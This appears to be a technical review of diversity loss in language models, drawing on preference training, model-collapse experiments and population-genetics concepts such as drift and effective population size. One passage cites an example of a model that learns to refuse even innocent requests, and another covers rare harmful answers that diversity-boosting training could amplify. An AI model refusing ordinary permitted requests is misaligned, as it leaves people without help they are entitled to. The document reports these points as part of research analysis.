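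One of Li and colleagues' examples also shows a drawback that a win rate can miss. A user asks for one place to buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. The Darling model suggests Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, but adds a long justification every time.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and report higher accuracy than with GRPO, both on a single try and over repeated tries. Multiplying the quality and diversity scores helps here because a wrong answer scores zero for quality and so gets no reward for being different.

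### Changing the data

Much of the loss can happen during SFT, before preference training starts. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that this loss grows with model size and describes a way to reduce it. The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and Llama 3, with 1 to 70 billion. They asked the models for stories and measured variety by the entropy of labels such as genre and location. Stories became more varied with size among the base models but less varied among the instruction-tuned ones.

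The released assistants had been through preference training as well as SFT, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT. In separate SFT experiments, models that fitted the training data more closely produced less varied stories, and adding examples reduced variety further. Skobelev and colleagues' models came closer to human variety with more examples, but those examples were answers from many people, and SFT tends to reproduce the variety in its training data.

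The proposed remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates the choice of subject from the way the model writes about it. During pretraining, the researchers preceded each document with a short description of details such as its topic, field and main event. During SFT, they put a similar description between the request and the answer, but trained the model only on the answer. The finished model first writes a description and then an answer to match. Its choice of subject therefore stays close to what it learned in pretraining, while its way of answering comes from SFT.

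On the story test, an annotated model with 2.5 billion weights closed about 85% of the diversity gap between standard SFT and the base model. Annotated models were also more varied on three other benchmarks, and the researchers report a better trade-off between diversity and quality than with standard SFT. But developers have to annotate documents and pretrain on them, so the method can't be used on a finished model. The 85% result comes from a model far smaller than the 70-billion-weight assistants in which the gap was widest.

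### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy to apply needs no training. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute mode collapse to raters' preference for typical text, propose a prompt called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks the model to sample five answers at random from all those it could give, and to state the probability of each. In another version, the user asks for answers from the "tails", each with a probability below 10%.

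They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, whereas a model asked for a set of jokes with probabilities gives a typical set, which has to contain several. When they asked directly for a US state, the answer was California 95% of the time. When they asked for a set of states with probabilities, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave closely matched how often the states appear in a large pretraining collection.

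Verbalized Sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly did. Zhang and colleagues also report that human ratings improved by 25.7%, that factual accuracy and safety did not fall, and that more capable models benefited more. Quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once, so they split larger sets across several requests.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling performs about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, Llama 8B covered 89.3% of the valid answers with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt and 92.4% when asked for a plain list, with up to 100 answers in each case. Most of the benefit in this test seems to come from requesting many answers together rather than from asking for their probabilities.

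Stated probabilities may be more useful for predicting how much people vary. *CogGym* (2026) compares people and models on psychology experiments. It estimates the spread of responses both by running a model ten times and by asking it to state the distribution of human responses. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stated distribution matched the human one more closely than the ten runs did in the vast majority of experiments. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but the repeated answers were also much more alike than people's. The model can therefore describe variation that rarely appears in its own answers.

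### Lost from the weights or left unsampled

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning after training has finished, but they did not test prompts that ask for several answers together. They suppressed the written reasoning but still drew 16 separate answers to the same ordinary request. The success of these prompts may therefore not contradict their conclusion.

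When a model is asked to list five different jokes, each new joke depends on the request and the jokes already written, so the model can avoid repeating itself. But if it answers 16 times separately, and one joke has a 95% probability each time, most of the answers will be that joke, with or without written reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues' experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that removing the reasoning does not restore variety.

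Poetry offers more evidence that some variety remains in the weights but rarely appears in the output. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. Even under their strictest definition of a rhyme, every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other favourite words differed between model families. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%.

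The concentration figures are hard to compare because the human collection had only 1,442 poems, while each model wrote about 70,000. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and tends to cover a larger share of the total. The range of topics drew out many of the rare words, which shows that varying the request can bring out words that a single request rarely would. The large vocabularies therefore do not show that a model would use them if asked for the same poem repeatedly.

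Other experiments suggest that asking for several answers cannot fully restore a base model's diversity. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asking for several diverse stories at once raised diversity, but not to the level of the base models. Zhang and colleagues themselves report that Verbalized Sampling recovered 66.8% of a base model's diversity.

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, changed the weights directly. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they replaced a block of layers in the finished assistant with the same layers from its base model. To choose the block, they tested every possible one on requests for a random digit or letter within a given range. Among the blocks that preserved at least 90% of the assistant's success at giving a valid answer, they chose the one that spread its responses most evenly over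 the valid answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, they restored six layers near the middle.

The hybrid models gave more varied answers in creative writing, open-ended questions and mathematics, across three model families, while quality stayed high. Restoring the layers also increased diversity when prompts already asked for several answers, which suggests that such prompts alone do not recover all the variety the assistant had lost. But some of the gain could be errors, since restoring more layers also produced more invalid digits and letters.

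Prompting can therefore recover a substantial part of the lost variety, but recovering another part seems to require changing the weights. The proportions probably depend on the model and task. Researchers could help measure them by using a prompt that asks for several answers on each Olmo 3 checkpoint, to see whether SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning removes the variety that prompts cannot recover.

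### Which variety to keep

Casper and colleagues observe that mode collapse is hard to address because it can help in some cases and harm in others. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that mode collapse might even be desirable for safety. They discuss using a language model to predict what people would write, such as the work of future safety researchers. Such a model becomes less trustworthy if it often writes things that no person would.

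They argue that pretraining strongly penalises a model for giving a low probability to something a person wrote, but only weakly for giving some probability to text that no person would write. If human approval indicates what a person might plausibly write, RLHF instead penalises answers outside the human range but does not force the model to cover that whole range. A collapsed model might therefore be a safer predictor of people, because it stays with text that people would recognise as human.

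This is a good reason to remove text that no person would write, but not to remove variety in what people do write. Hubinger and colleagues describe the RLHF penalty as a KL divergence from the human distribution, which reaches zero only when the model matches that distribution exactly, including its variety. They also see mode collapse as a warning sign, because it shows that models trained with reinforcement learning differ from what the theory predicts and so may differ in other, more worrying ways. One of their examples is a model that learns to avoid harm by refusing even innocent requests, which is safe in a narrow sense but useless.

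Collapse does not always remove mistakes either. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on questions designed to invite common misconceptions, a majority vote over 16 answers was less accurate than a single answer for every model they tested. When a model's most common answer is wrong, collapse makes the model give that answer more often. Preserving variety would help here only if the user could recognise the better answer.

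Remedies that boost rare answers can also boost wrong ones when the reward model makes a mistake. Suppose a model initially gives a correct answer 90% of the time and a plausible wrong one 10% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly gives both the same high score. At its optimum, standard training with a KL penalty keeps the wrong answer at 10%, but MARA raises it to 50%. Inverse probability scaling without a KL penalty would do the same. These methods therefore need a more reliable reward than standard training does.

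Soft Preference Learning has a different weakness: it makes all unlikely answers more common, good or bad. If a harmful answer is a million times less likely than the usual one after DPO, setting α to twice β makes it only a thousand times less likely. A win rate averaged over a few hundred requests would probably miss such an answer, so the quality results in these trials are weak evidence about rare harms. Zhang and colleagues found that Verbalized Sampling did not reduce safety, which is encouraging, but that method changes the prompt, and the result does not show that changes to training are equally safe. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can also preserve undesirable answers if the reward does not penalise them enough, and they recommend combining their method with separate safeguards for truthfulness and harm.

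In mathematics and programming, a checker can distinguish useful variety from errors reasonably well. On contested political or moral questions, developers have to decide which minority views an assistant should express, and how often, before they can choose a reward threshold or a value of α.

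## Theory and experiments on repeated training on model output

Developers sometimes train one model on another's output, as Olmo 3's developers did. If the new model's output is later used to train another model, losses of variety can build up. Some of these losses come from drift, in which rare content disappears by chance because a sample is finite. Geneticists have had a theory of drift since about 1930.

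### Drift in its simplest form

In the Wright–Fisher model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, each generation is formed by picking a member of the previous one at random, copying it, putting it back and repeating this until there are n copies. The copies then replace the old generation. No type has an advantage, so each type's expected share stays the same, but its actual share rises or falls by chance, and a type that gets no copies is lost permanently.

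Heterozygosity, the chance that two random draws are of different types, falls at a predictable rate. Suppose it is H in the old generation, and we draw twice from the new one, putting the first member back before the second draw. With probability 1/n, we pick the same member twice, so the types match. Otherwise we pick two different members. Each was an independent draw from the old generation, so their types differ with probability H. The expected heterozygosity of the new generation is therefore H(1 − 1/n), and after t generations it is

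H₀(1 − 1/n)^t

where H₀ is the starting value. When n is 200, each generation loses 0.5% of the remaining heterozygosity, and about 61% is left after 100 generations.

Rare types disappear much faster than this suggests. The probability that n draws all miss a type of frequency p is (1 − p)^n. When n is 200, a type with a 1% share has a 13% chance of disappearing in one generation and about a 70% chance within ten. Heterozygosity falls by only 5% over those ten generations because it depends mostly on common types, so a lineage can lose most of its rare types with little change in this measure.

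If the process continues long enough, only one type remains. Each type's chance of being that type equals its original share, so a type that starts at 1% has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

### From copying to retraining

For a simple enough learner, training has the same effect as copying texts. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves this for a model that learns only how common each word is. If a word appears 6 times in 200 words of training text, the best-fitting model gives it a probability of 3%. Drawing 200 new words from that model is exactly one Wright–Fisher generation. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies the same argument to items that can stand for facts, abilities or behaviours. Heterozygosity in Gilestro's simulations fell as the formula predicts, to within 0.5%.

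*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the same law for a simple model that predicts the next word from the preceding ones. Here n is the number of training examples for one context, not the size of the whole dataset. A billion-word dataset might contain only 20 continuations of an unusual phrase. With n = 20, the expected variety of those continuations falls by 5% per generation, leaving about 60% after ten generations.

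Riis also ran the process on real books, using a model that predicts each word from the previous two. The model learned from the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen or Charles Darwin, wrote new text, and learned again from the result. When the new text replaced all of the old, between 41% and 47% of the original vocabulary remained after 12 generations, but only 17% to 21% of the original three-word sequences did. When a two-word context has disappeared, the model falls back on one word of context, so the writing can stay fluent while it becomes more generic. Drift also removed rare spelling variants from Austen's text, because it removes rare forms whether or not they are valuable.

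Replacing only half of the text each time preserved far more of the vocabulary, between 81% and 84%. This is puzzling because Riis's theory predicts that partial replacement only delays the losses, and by much less than this. The theory assumes that the retained text is chosen at random from the current collection each time, so original passages gradually disappear too. The experiment may instead have kept many of the same original passages throughout, which would have protected their words.

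### Learners that smooth or sharpen

Neural networks do more than count the items in their training data, so they depart from the Wright–Fisher model. Gilestro measured these departures by retraining small networks on their own output. Two networks that generate sequences were smoothing learners, which give some probability to items not in their training data. They collapsed more slowly than drift predicts, but they kept producing spurious items. A network that draws handwritten digits was a sharpening learner, which makes common items even more common, and it collapsed faster. It started with 30 kinds of digit (ten digits in three thicknesses) and was drawing only one by the fifteenth generation.

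Gilestro could reproduce both departures by adding one setting to the simulation. Smoothing works like mutation, because it can bring back a lost type. Sharpening works like a sampling temperature below 1. If two types start with shares of 75% and 25% and each generation applies a temperature of 0.9, the split after ten generations is 96% to 4%, even with samples large enough to make drift negligible. Unlike drift, sharpening therefore favours types that are already common.

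Smoothing can also hide damage from researchers who count the types a model can still produce, because the model may retain nearly all of them but give many the wrong probabilities. Gilestro therefore used KL divergence to measure how far the whole distribution had moved from the original.

These networks were small, and the direction of the bias in a large language model may depend on how developers generate the training data. Sampling at a low temperature or discarding unlikely words makes the output less varied, whichever way the network itself is biased.

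### The first collapse experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguish early model collapse, in which rare cases disappear, from late collapse, in which the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They name three causes: finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and training procedures that fail to find the best fit. They consider finite samples the main cause.

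To test the effect, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the articles and had it write the next 64. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations. They measured each model's perplexity on real text, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. The model trained on real articles scored 34. Training on model output raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of it each time.

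Later generations wrote more text to which the original model assigned high probability, as expected from drift, but also some text that the original model would almost never produce. Wright–Fisher sampling only copies existing types, so it cannot account for this unlikely text. The lineage must therefore have been accumulating errors as well as losing variety.

The researchers' use of beam search also makes this an imperfect test of drift. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This sharpens the output in every generation, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of finite samples. But the models in every generation continued real Wikipedia text, which may have slowed the decline.

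### Replacing data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object that most earlier experiments replaced the old data in every generation, whereas data on the internet accumulate. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one condition, the next model trained only on these new stories. In the other, it trained on the original stories plus everything the earlier models had written.

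The models' error on held-out original stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old data, but stayed the same or fell when they were added to it. Because adding stories also gave the models more training data, the researchers tried replacing the old data with a larger set of new stories each time. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so quantity alone does not explain the benefit of keeping the old data.

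A calculation for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, shows why accumulation helps. Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that with replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so generation t has t times the error of the first. With accumulation, the newest data make up only 1/t of the training set in generation t, so their noise shifts the fit by 1/t as much and adds 1/t² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below 1.65 times that of the first model.

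The same argument applies to heterozygosity. If each generation adds n samples to a growing pool, generation t multiplies the expected heterozygosity by 1 − 1/(nt²) instead of 1 − 1/n. The table shows the percentage of the original heterozygosity that remains when n is 200.

| Generations | Old data replaced | New data added to old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 60.6% | 99.2% |
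| 500 | 8.2% | 99.2% |

The original data stay in the pool, so no type in the first sample can disappear from it. This calculation assumes an exact copier that trains on the whole pool, however large it gets.

Accumulation still has limits. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as rising error, but a model can lose variety without a large rise in error. When they trained a network to generate faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error considerably, but later generations seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. The final model can also be worse than one trained on real data alone, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025).

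Dohmatob and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025). As Gilestro summarises it, if model output remains any fixed share of the training data, larger datasets never close the gap to a model trained on real data. For example, if a type makes up 5% of real data but 1% of model output, and a tenth of the training data is model output, the type makes up 4.6% of the training data, however much data developers collect in those proportions.

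Dohmatob and colleagues show that error need not shrink to zero as the dataset grows, which is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that it need not keep growing from one generation to the next. In the regression calculation, a larger dataset also improves the model that generates the synthetic data, so that model's errors shrink, whereas in the 5% example they stay fixed.

### Which assumptions fit current practice

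For pretraining, accumulation is the more realistic assumption. Seddik and colleagues say that training only on the previous model's output is unlikely in practice and treat it as a worst case. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta's training collections grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and presumably contained both human and machine text. But developers also filter their collections, so they do not keep everything.

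The later training stages are closer to the worst case. Gilestro cites two 2024 technical reports, on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 and Microsoft's Phi-4, as evidence that most of leading developers' alignment data is synthetic, with the share above 98% in documented cases. A student may therefore see few human-written examples during SFT. But it usually starts from a base model pretrained on a lot of human text, and the chain from teacher to student may be only one or two generations long, not ten or a hundred.

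The expected drift also depends on which sample size n is relevant. Olmo 3's reasoning model was trained to imitate about 2.3 million solutions. If n were 2.3 million, one generation would remove less than a millionth of the heterozygosity. But if a teacher model answers a particular prompt only five times, an idea with a 10% chance of appearing in each answer has a 59% chance of being absent from all five. The student model may still learn the idea from answers to similar prompts, so the appropriate n, which effective population size is meant to estimate, probably lies between these extremes.

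### When someone chooses what to keep

Under drift, the next model's training data are a random sample. In practice, people and software choose which output to publish and which to train on. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compared random and deliberate choice. Two 7-billion-weight models each wrote 50,000 passages per generation for ten generations. The researchers kept all the passages, a random 70%, or the best 70% as judged by a larger model. They fine-tuned the original base model in every generation, so losses could pass from one generation to the next only through the data.

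One of the researchers' measures was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Of the two filters, only the quality filter sustained the score. Both kept the same number of passages, so a drift formula based on that number would predict the same loss for each. The difference must come from which passages each filter kept. But because the score measures regular structure rather than variety, this result does not show that quality filters preserve different ideas.

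Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, found that selection has a similar influence in image generation. They repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on its own pictures, and quality declined in every setting they tried, even when they accumulated data across rounds. The most important factor was the guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt and, like temperature, trades variety against quality. High values led to garish, repetitive patterns and low values to blur. They attribute this to selection that cuts off one end of a distribution and so shifts its average, whereas drift has no consistent direction.

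### Publishing the usual or publishing the good

Riis gives a theory of how the choice of what to publish affects later models. In it, many writers, human or artificial, learn from one public collection of text and add to it. Each predicts the next word from a short window of preceding words, but can look a few steps ahead before deciding what to publish. Riis distinguishes descriptive publication, in which the writers publish text that reflects the collection's current statistics, from normative publication, in which they apply a standard such as quality, correctness or novelty.

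In the theory, descriptive publication can only settle in a "shallow" state, in which the short window already contains everything useful for predicting the next word and looking ahead gives no benefit. Normative publication can preserve longer-range structure. For example, a mathematical proof may depend on an assumption made many pages earlier. If writers publish only valid proofs, the collection keeps that connection, though a short-window model could not reproduce it. Riis measures this extra structure as the KL divergence between the collection and text generated from the short window alone. It is at most L × log₂ s bits, where L is the number of steps the writers look ahead and s is the size of the vocabulary.

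The favourable result follows partly from its assumptions. Riis proves it for standards that require structure the short-window model cannot produce, so the survival of this structure is unsurprising. The theorem also assumes an unlimited collection of text, which rules out drift.

More importantly for behavioural diversity, a collection of text can have deep structure but little variety. A collection of one proof repeated a million times would have plenty of long-range structure but only one proof. In Riis's illustration with Conan Doyle's fiction, when the model favoured words that would let it keep using its full two-word context, it could do so for longer, but its text became more repetitive.

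Later models inherit either kind of change. Riis proves that a sufficiently flexible model, trained to predict published text, learns the statistics of what writers published, not of everything they considered. If writers publish only finished solutions, later models aren't trained on failed attempts, although these can help a model learn how to search for a solution.

### Repeated choice by users

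Many image generators show users several pictures and let them pick one to enlarge. Some training datasets contain only the chosen pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers train each new model only on such choices. In every round, the current model produces K samples, and a user picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward. This rule generalises the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options.

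As K becomes very large, one round multiplies each answer's probability by e^r and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t rounds, the multiplier is e^(tr). This matches the optimum for RLHF with β = 1/t, so ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1 and a hundred rounds to 0.01. Developers can therefore produce the effect of preference training by training on what users liked, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

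Smaller values of K make selection weaker, because one round can make an answer at most K times as likely. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often and 60% of users prefer A. If users choose between two samples at a time (K = 2), A's share is 55% after one round and 89% after ten. With a very large K, it would be 98% after ten rounds, the same as RLHF with a β of 0.1. Even with K = 2, ten rounds reduce heterozygosity from 0.50 to 0.20, a loss of 61%. Drift with an n of 200 would remove only 5% over ten rounds.

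Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Selection thus works faster when quality varies more, but it also reduces that variation. Eventually every answer has the highest reward that the original model could achieve, so the variance of the reward is zero.

If several answers tie for the highest reward, they all remain and keep their original proportions, just as tied answers do at the optimum with a KL penalty. However, the proof ignores drift by assuming that each new model learns the exact distribution of the chosen samples. With a finite sample, drift would continue among the tied answers and could eventually leave just one.

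The researchers illustrate the theory with a generator of small pictures in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. When they selected pictures that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the output became almost entirely aeroplanes within ten rounds. When they instead selected pictures that the classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the class, the class proportions still grew more and more unequal, apparently because its confidence was higher for some classes than others. A standard that seems neutral can therefore reduce variety if it favours some types. When the researchers mixed real pictures into each round, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

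The theory also assumes that users' preferences never change, but people may come to like what models often show them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to preferences that change along with the model, and lists preference drift and diversity collapse as risks.

### Why drift formulas are not enough

Preference training is a form of selection, so drift formulas alone do not describe it. The expected loss from drift shrinks as developers collect more samples. In the example where 60% of users prefer A, the expected result does not depend on the number of samples, so a million times as much data would still leave A's share at 89% after ten rounds, with less random variation around that figure. To slow the loss from selection, developers have to change what they reward, select less strongly, or bring in answers from elsewhere.

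Selection also changes which types drift is likely to remove. Suppose an idea appears in 1% of a model's answers, and the next model trains on 200 of those answers. If the 200 are chosen at random, there is a 13% chance that none contains the idea. That chance rises to 37% if raters dislike the idea and selection halves its share to 0.5%, and falls to under 2% if they like it and its share doubles to 2%.

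Developers could estimate how much drift and selection each contribute by running several lineages from the same starting model with the same data sources and reward. Drift alone would remove different ideas from different lineages, while selection would tend to remove the same ones from all of them. The test would be harder to interpret if the learner sharpens its distribution, making common answers more common, because this would also remove the same rare ideas every time. Developers could measure how much of the shared loss occurs without the reward by training a second set of lineages on randomly chosen answers instead of preferred ones.

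## Effective population size as a measure for model lineages

In the Wright–Fisher model, every member of a population has the same chance of leaving copies, but in a real herd one popular bull can father thousands of calves while most bulls father none. The effective population size (Ne) is the size of an idealised population that would lose diversity by drift as fast as the real one. Palamara (2013), in *Population Genetics of Identity By Descent*, describes such an estimate as a projection of the real history onto the idealised model. Classical methods estimate humanity's Ne at only about 10,000 people.

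### How breeders calculate it

Animals carry two copies of each gene, so N animals carry 2N copies, and heterozygosity falls by a fraction 1/(2Ne) per generation, compared with 1/n in the formula for copied text. Inbreeding, the chance that an animal's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestral copy, rises at the corresponding rate.

With Nm breeding males and Nf breeding females,

Ne = 4NmNf/(Nm + Nf)

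A herd of ten bulls and 1,000 cows has an effective population size (Ne) of about 40. Every calf gets half its genes from a bull, so two random gene copies have a one in four chance of both coming from bulls and, if they do, a one in ten chance of coming from the same bull. Another thousand cows would raise Ne by only 0.2, while ten more bulls would nearly double it.

If the population size N changes between generations, breeders calculate Ne as the harmonic mean of N, which is the number of generations divided by the sum of 1/N over those generations. Four generations of 1,000 animals and one of 10 give an Ne of 48, although the ordinary average is 802.

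Selection lowers Ne further. Relatives resemble each other, so breeders who pick the best animals tend to pick several from the same families, generation after generation. The geneticist Alan Robertson pointed this out in 1961, as Hill explains in *Impact of selection on effective population size*. Later calculations showed that such selection could raise the rate of inbreeding by about 75% over that of an unselected population. The extra drift affects all genes, including those unrelated to the selected trait.

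### Millions of cattle, an effective size near 100

There are millions of Holstein dairy cattle, but artificial insemination lets breeders use very few bulls. *Trends in genome-wide and region-specific genetic diversity* (Doekes, Veerkamp and colleagues, 2018) estimated Ne from the pedigrees and DNA of 6,280 Dutch and Flemish bulls. *Effect of genomic selection on rate of inbreeding and coancestry* (Makanjuola, Miglior and colleagues, 2020) did the same for 205,755 North American Holsteins. *Estimating Linkage Disequilibrium and Effective Population Size Across Generations in Holstein Cattle* (Salehi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2025) estimated it from the DNA of 2,127 animals in eight countries.

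| Holstein population | Period | Ne |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Flemish bulls | born 1986–2015 | 69–102 |
| Dutch and Flemish bulls | born 2011–2015 | 18–28 |
| North American cattle | born 1990–2018 | 43–66 |
| North American cattle | ten years with genomic selection | 24–42 |
| Cattle in eight countries | most recent generation | 74–171 |

The fourth row gives Ne calculated from Makanjuola and colleagues' inbreeding rates of 1.19% to 2.06% per generation. The low figures in the second and fourth rows come from the period after breeders adopted genomic selection, around 2010. They could then predict a bull's value from its DNA at birth instead of waiting for its daughters' milk records. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method raised yearly genetic gain by 33% in French Holsteins and halved the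 time between generations.

The higher figures in the last row don't show that the breed has recovered. Salehi and colleagues inferred Ne from correlations between variants at different places in the genome. This method is noisy in small samples, and their Dutch sample had only 20 animals. Even for a breed with such good records, estimates of Ne can differ by a factor of two or more.

### What a small effective size costs

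*Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* reports Robertson's 1960 conclusion that the total improvement selection can achieve should be 2Ne times the gain in the first generation, provided that gene variants become fixed slowly. A simple sum gives the same result. If Ne is 50, drift removes 1% of the remaining variation per generation, and the gain shrinks in proportion. A first gain of 50 litres of milk is followed by 49.5, then about 49, and the whole series adds up to 5,000 litres, or 100 times the first gain.

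In a later experiment, researchers selected fruit flies for 50 generations. The results supported the general idea, since lines with more parents responded more, and lines reduced to fewer parents after 16 generations fell behind immediately. However, the results fitted the theoretical models poorly, and much of the response seemed to come from a few genes with large effects.

Holsteins are still improving, but this is weak evidence that a small Ne is harmless, because a plateau may take many generations to appear. In *What can livestock breeders learn from conservation genetics and vice versa?*, Kristensen, Hoffmann and colleagues (2015) found no sign of a plateau in commercial dairy breeds with an Ne below 100. But they also note that experiments on mice and flies typically take up to 30 generations to reach one, which for cattle would mean 90 to 120 years. In the simple calculation above,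 half the total gain would take about 69 generations.

Conservationists set minimum values for Ne. Under the 50/500 rule, which dates from 1980, a population needs an Ne of at least 50 to avoid harm from inbreeding in the short term, and at least 500 to keep its ability to adapt in the long term. At an Ne of 50, inbreeding rises by 1% per generation. According to *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, the rule helped shape the international criteria for classifying endangered species. In 2022 the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted an indicator based on the share of a species' populations with an Ne above 500 (*The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*).

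Scientists disagree about both numbers. A 2014 letter, *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000*, argues for doubling them. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees, explains that the proposed lower threshold is 100 because an Ne of that size should limit the loss of fitness to 10% over five generations. Others consider 50 and 500 sufficient, according to *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters. Kristensen and colleagues accept that the ability to adapt depends on the trait and the environmental change, but still find the thresholds useful because officials might otherwise decide without any scientific basis.

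### Selecting the best animals under a cap on kinship

Breeders can limit the loss of diversity without giving up selection. Kinship between two animals is the probability that a gene copy drawn from one and a copy of the same gene drawn from the other come from a single ancestral copy. In optimal contribution selection, breeders choose each candidate's share c of the next generation's parentage to

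maximise Σ cᵢgᵢ, while keeping Σ cᵢcⱼfᵢⱼ below a cap

where gᵢ is the estimated genetic value of animal i and fᵢⱼ is its kinship with animal j. The second sum covers all pairs, including each animal with itself. An outstanding bull still gets many calves, but fewer if many of its relatives are also breeding.

Simulations support giving up some early gain. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Breeding Scheme Alternatives for Endangered Honeybee Subspecies*, the strongest selection brought the fastest gains at first but used up variation, and total gain after 100 years was highest at intermediate rates of inbreeding. For every trait and population size, at least one scheme with inbreeding below 1% per generation came within 5% of the best result. In *Most of the long-term genetic gain from optimum-contribution selection can be realised*, Henryon, Ostersen and colleagues (2015) report that, in their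 simulations, optimum-contribution selection kept most of its long-term gain even when practical restrictions ruled out some of the best solutions.

The field evidence is harder to interpret. Inbreeding fell temporarily after the Dutch-Flemish programme adopted optimal contribution selection around 2000. But around the same time the programme started to select for health, fertility and longevity as well as milk and body shape, so a more diverse set of bulls ranked highly. Inbreeding also fell at about that time, though by less, in Canadian and Danish Holsteins, where the method wasn't used. Doekes and colleagues think the method helped, but that its effect was limited because some chosen bulls were unavailable and breeders made decisions daily, while the calculation covers all candidates at one moment.

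After 2010, the yearly rate of inbreeding rose two- to fourfold, although the programme still capped kinship. The cap was based on pedigree, but breeders now ranked bulls by their DNA. Two bulls can share more DNA than their pedigree suggests, and the cap did not stop breeders from choosing such pairs. Between 2011 and 2015, inbreeding rose by 1.8% per generation when measured by pedigree and by 2.8% when measured by DNA.

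### What would count as an individual

To use Ne for language models, developers have to decide what counts as an animal and what counts as a gene variant. Gilestro treats each training sample as an individual and each fact, ability or behaviour as a type. If some samples are copies of others, the effective size is smaller than the number of samples. If half of a training set consists of ten answers copied many times and the other half of 1,000 different answers, its effective size is about 40, the same as the herd with ten bulls.

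Teacher models, such as the two behind Olmo 3's reasoning model, are an imperfect match for bulls because a bull has just two copies of each gene, while one teacher can give thousands of different answers. Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024), in *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?*, imagine a forest of 500 pines in which loggers leave one tree standing, with 5,000 seeds already fertilised by pollen from the whole forest. The Ne is about 4 and the seeds have 12.5% less heterozygosity than the forest had, but the pollen preserves almost every gene variant. The number of teachers is similarly uninformative unless developers also know how varied each teacher's answers are.

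Raters are closer to breeders than to individuals in the population, because they influence which answers survive but do not pass on answers of their own. Whole models can serve as individuals in a study of variety across many models, but not in a study of variety within one lineage.

For a model lineage, the most workable choice is to treat each sampled answer as an individual and the idea it expresses as its type. A generation is one round of training on the previous model's output. Developers would group the answers to each prompt by idea, calculate heterozygosity for that prompt, and average over prompts.

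The thresholds of 50 and 500 do not apply to language models. The threshold of 50 concerns the harm from inheriting two faulty copies of a gene, and a training sample has no equivalent of a second copy. The threshold of 500 depends on how fast new mutations replace lost variation, and nobody knows the equivalent rate for models.

### A worked estimate

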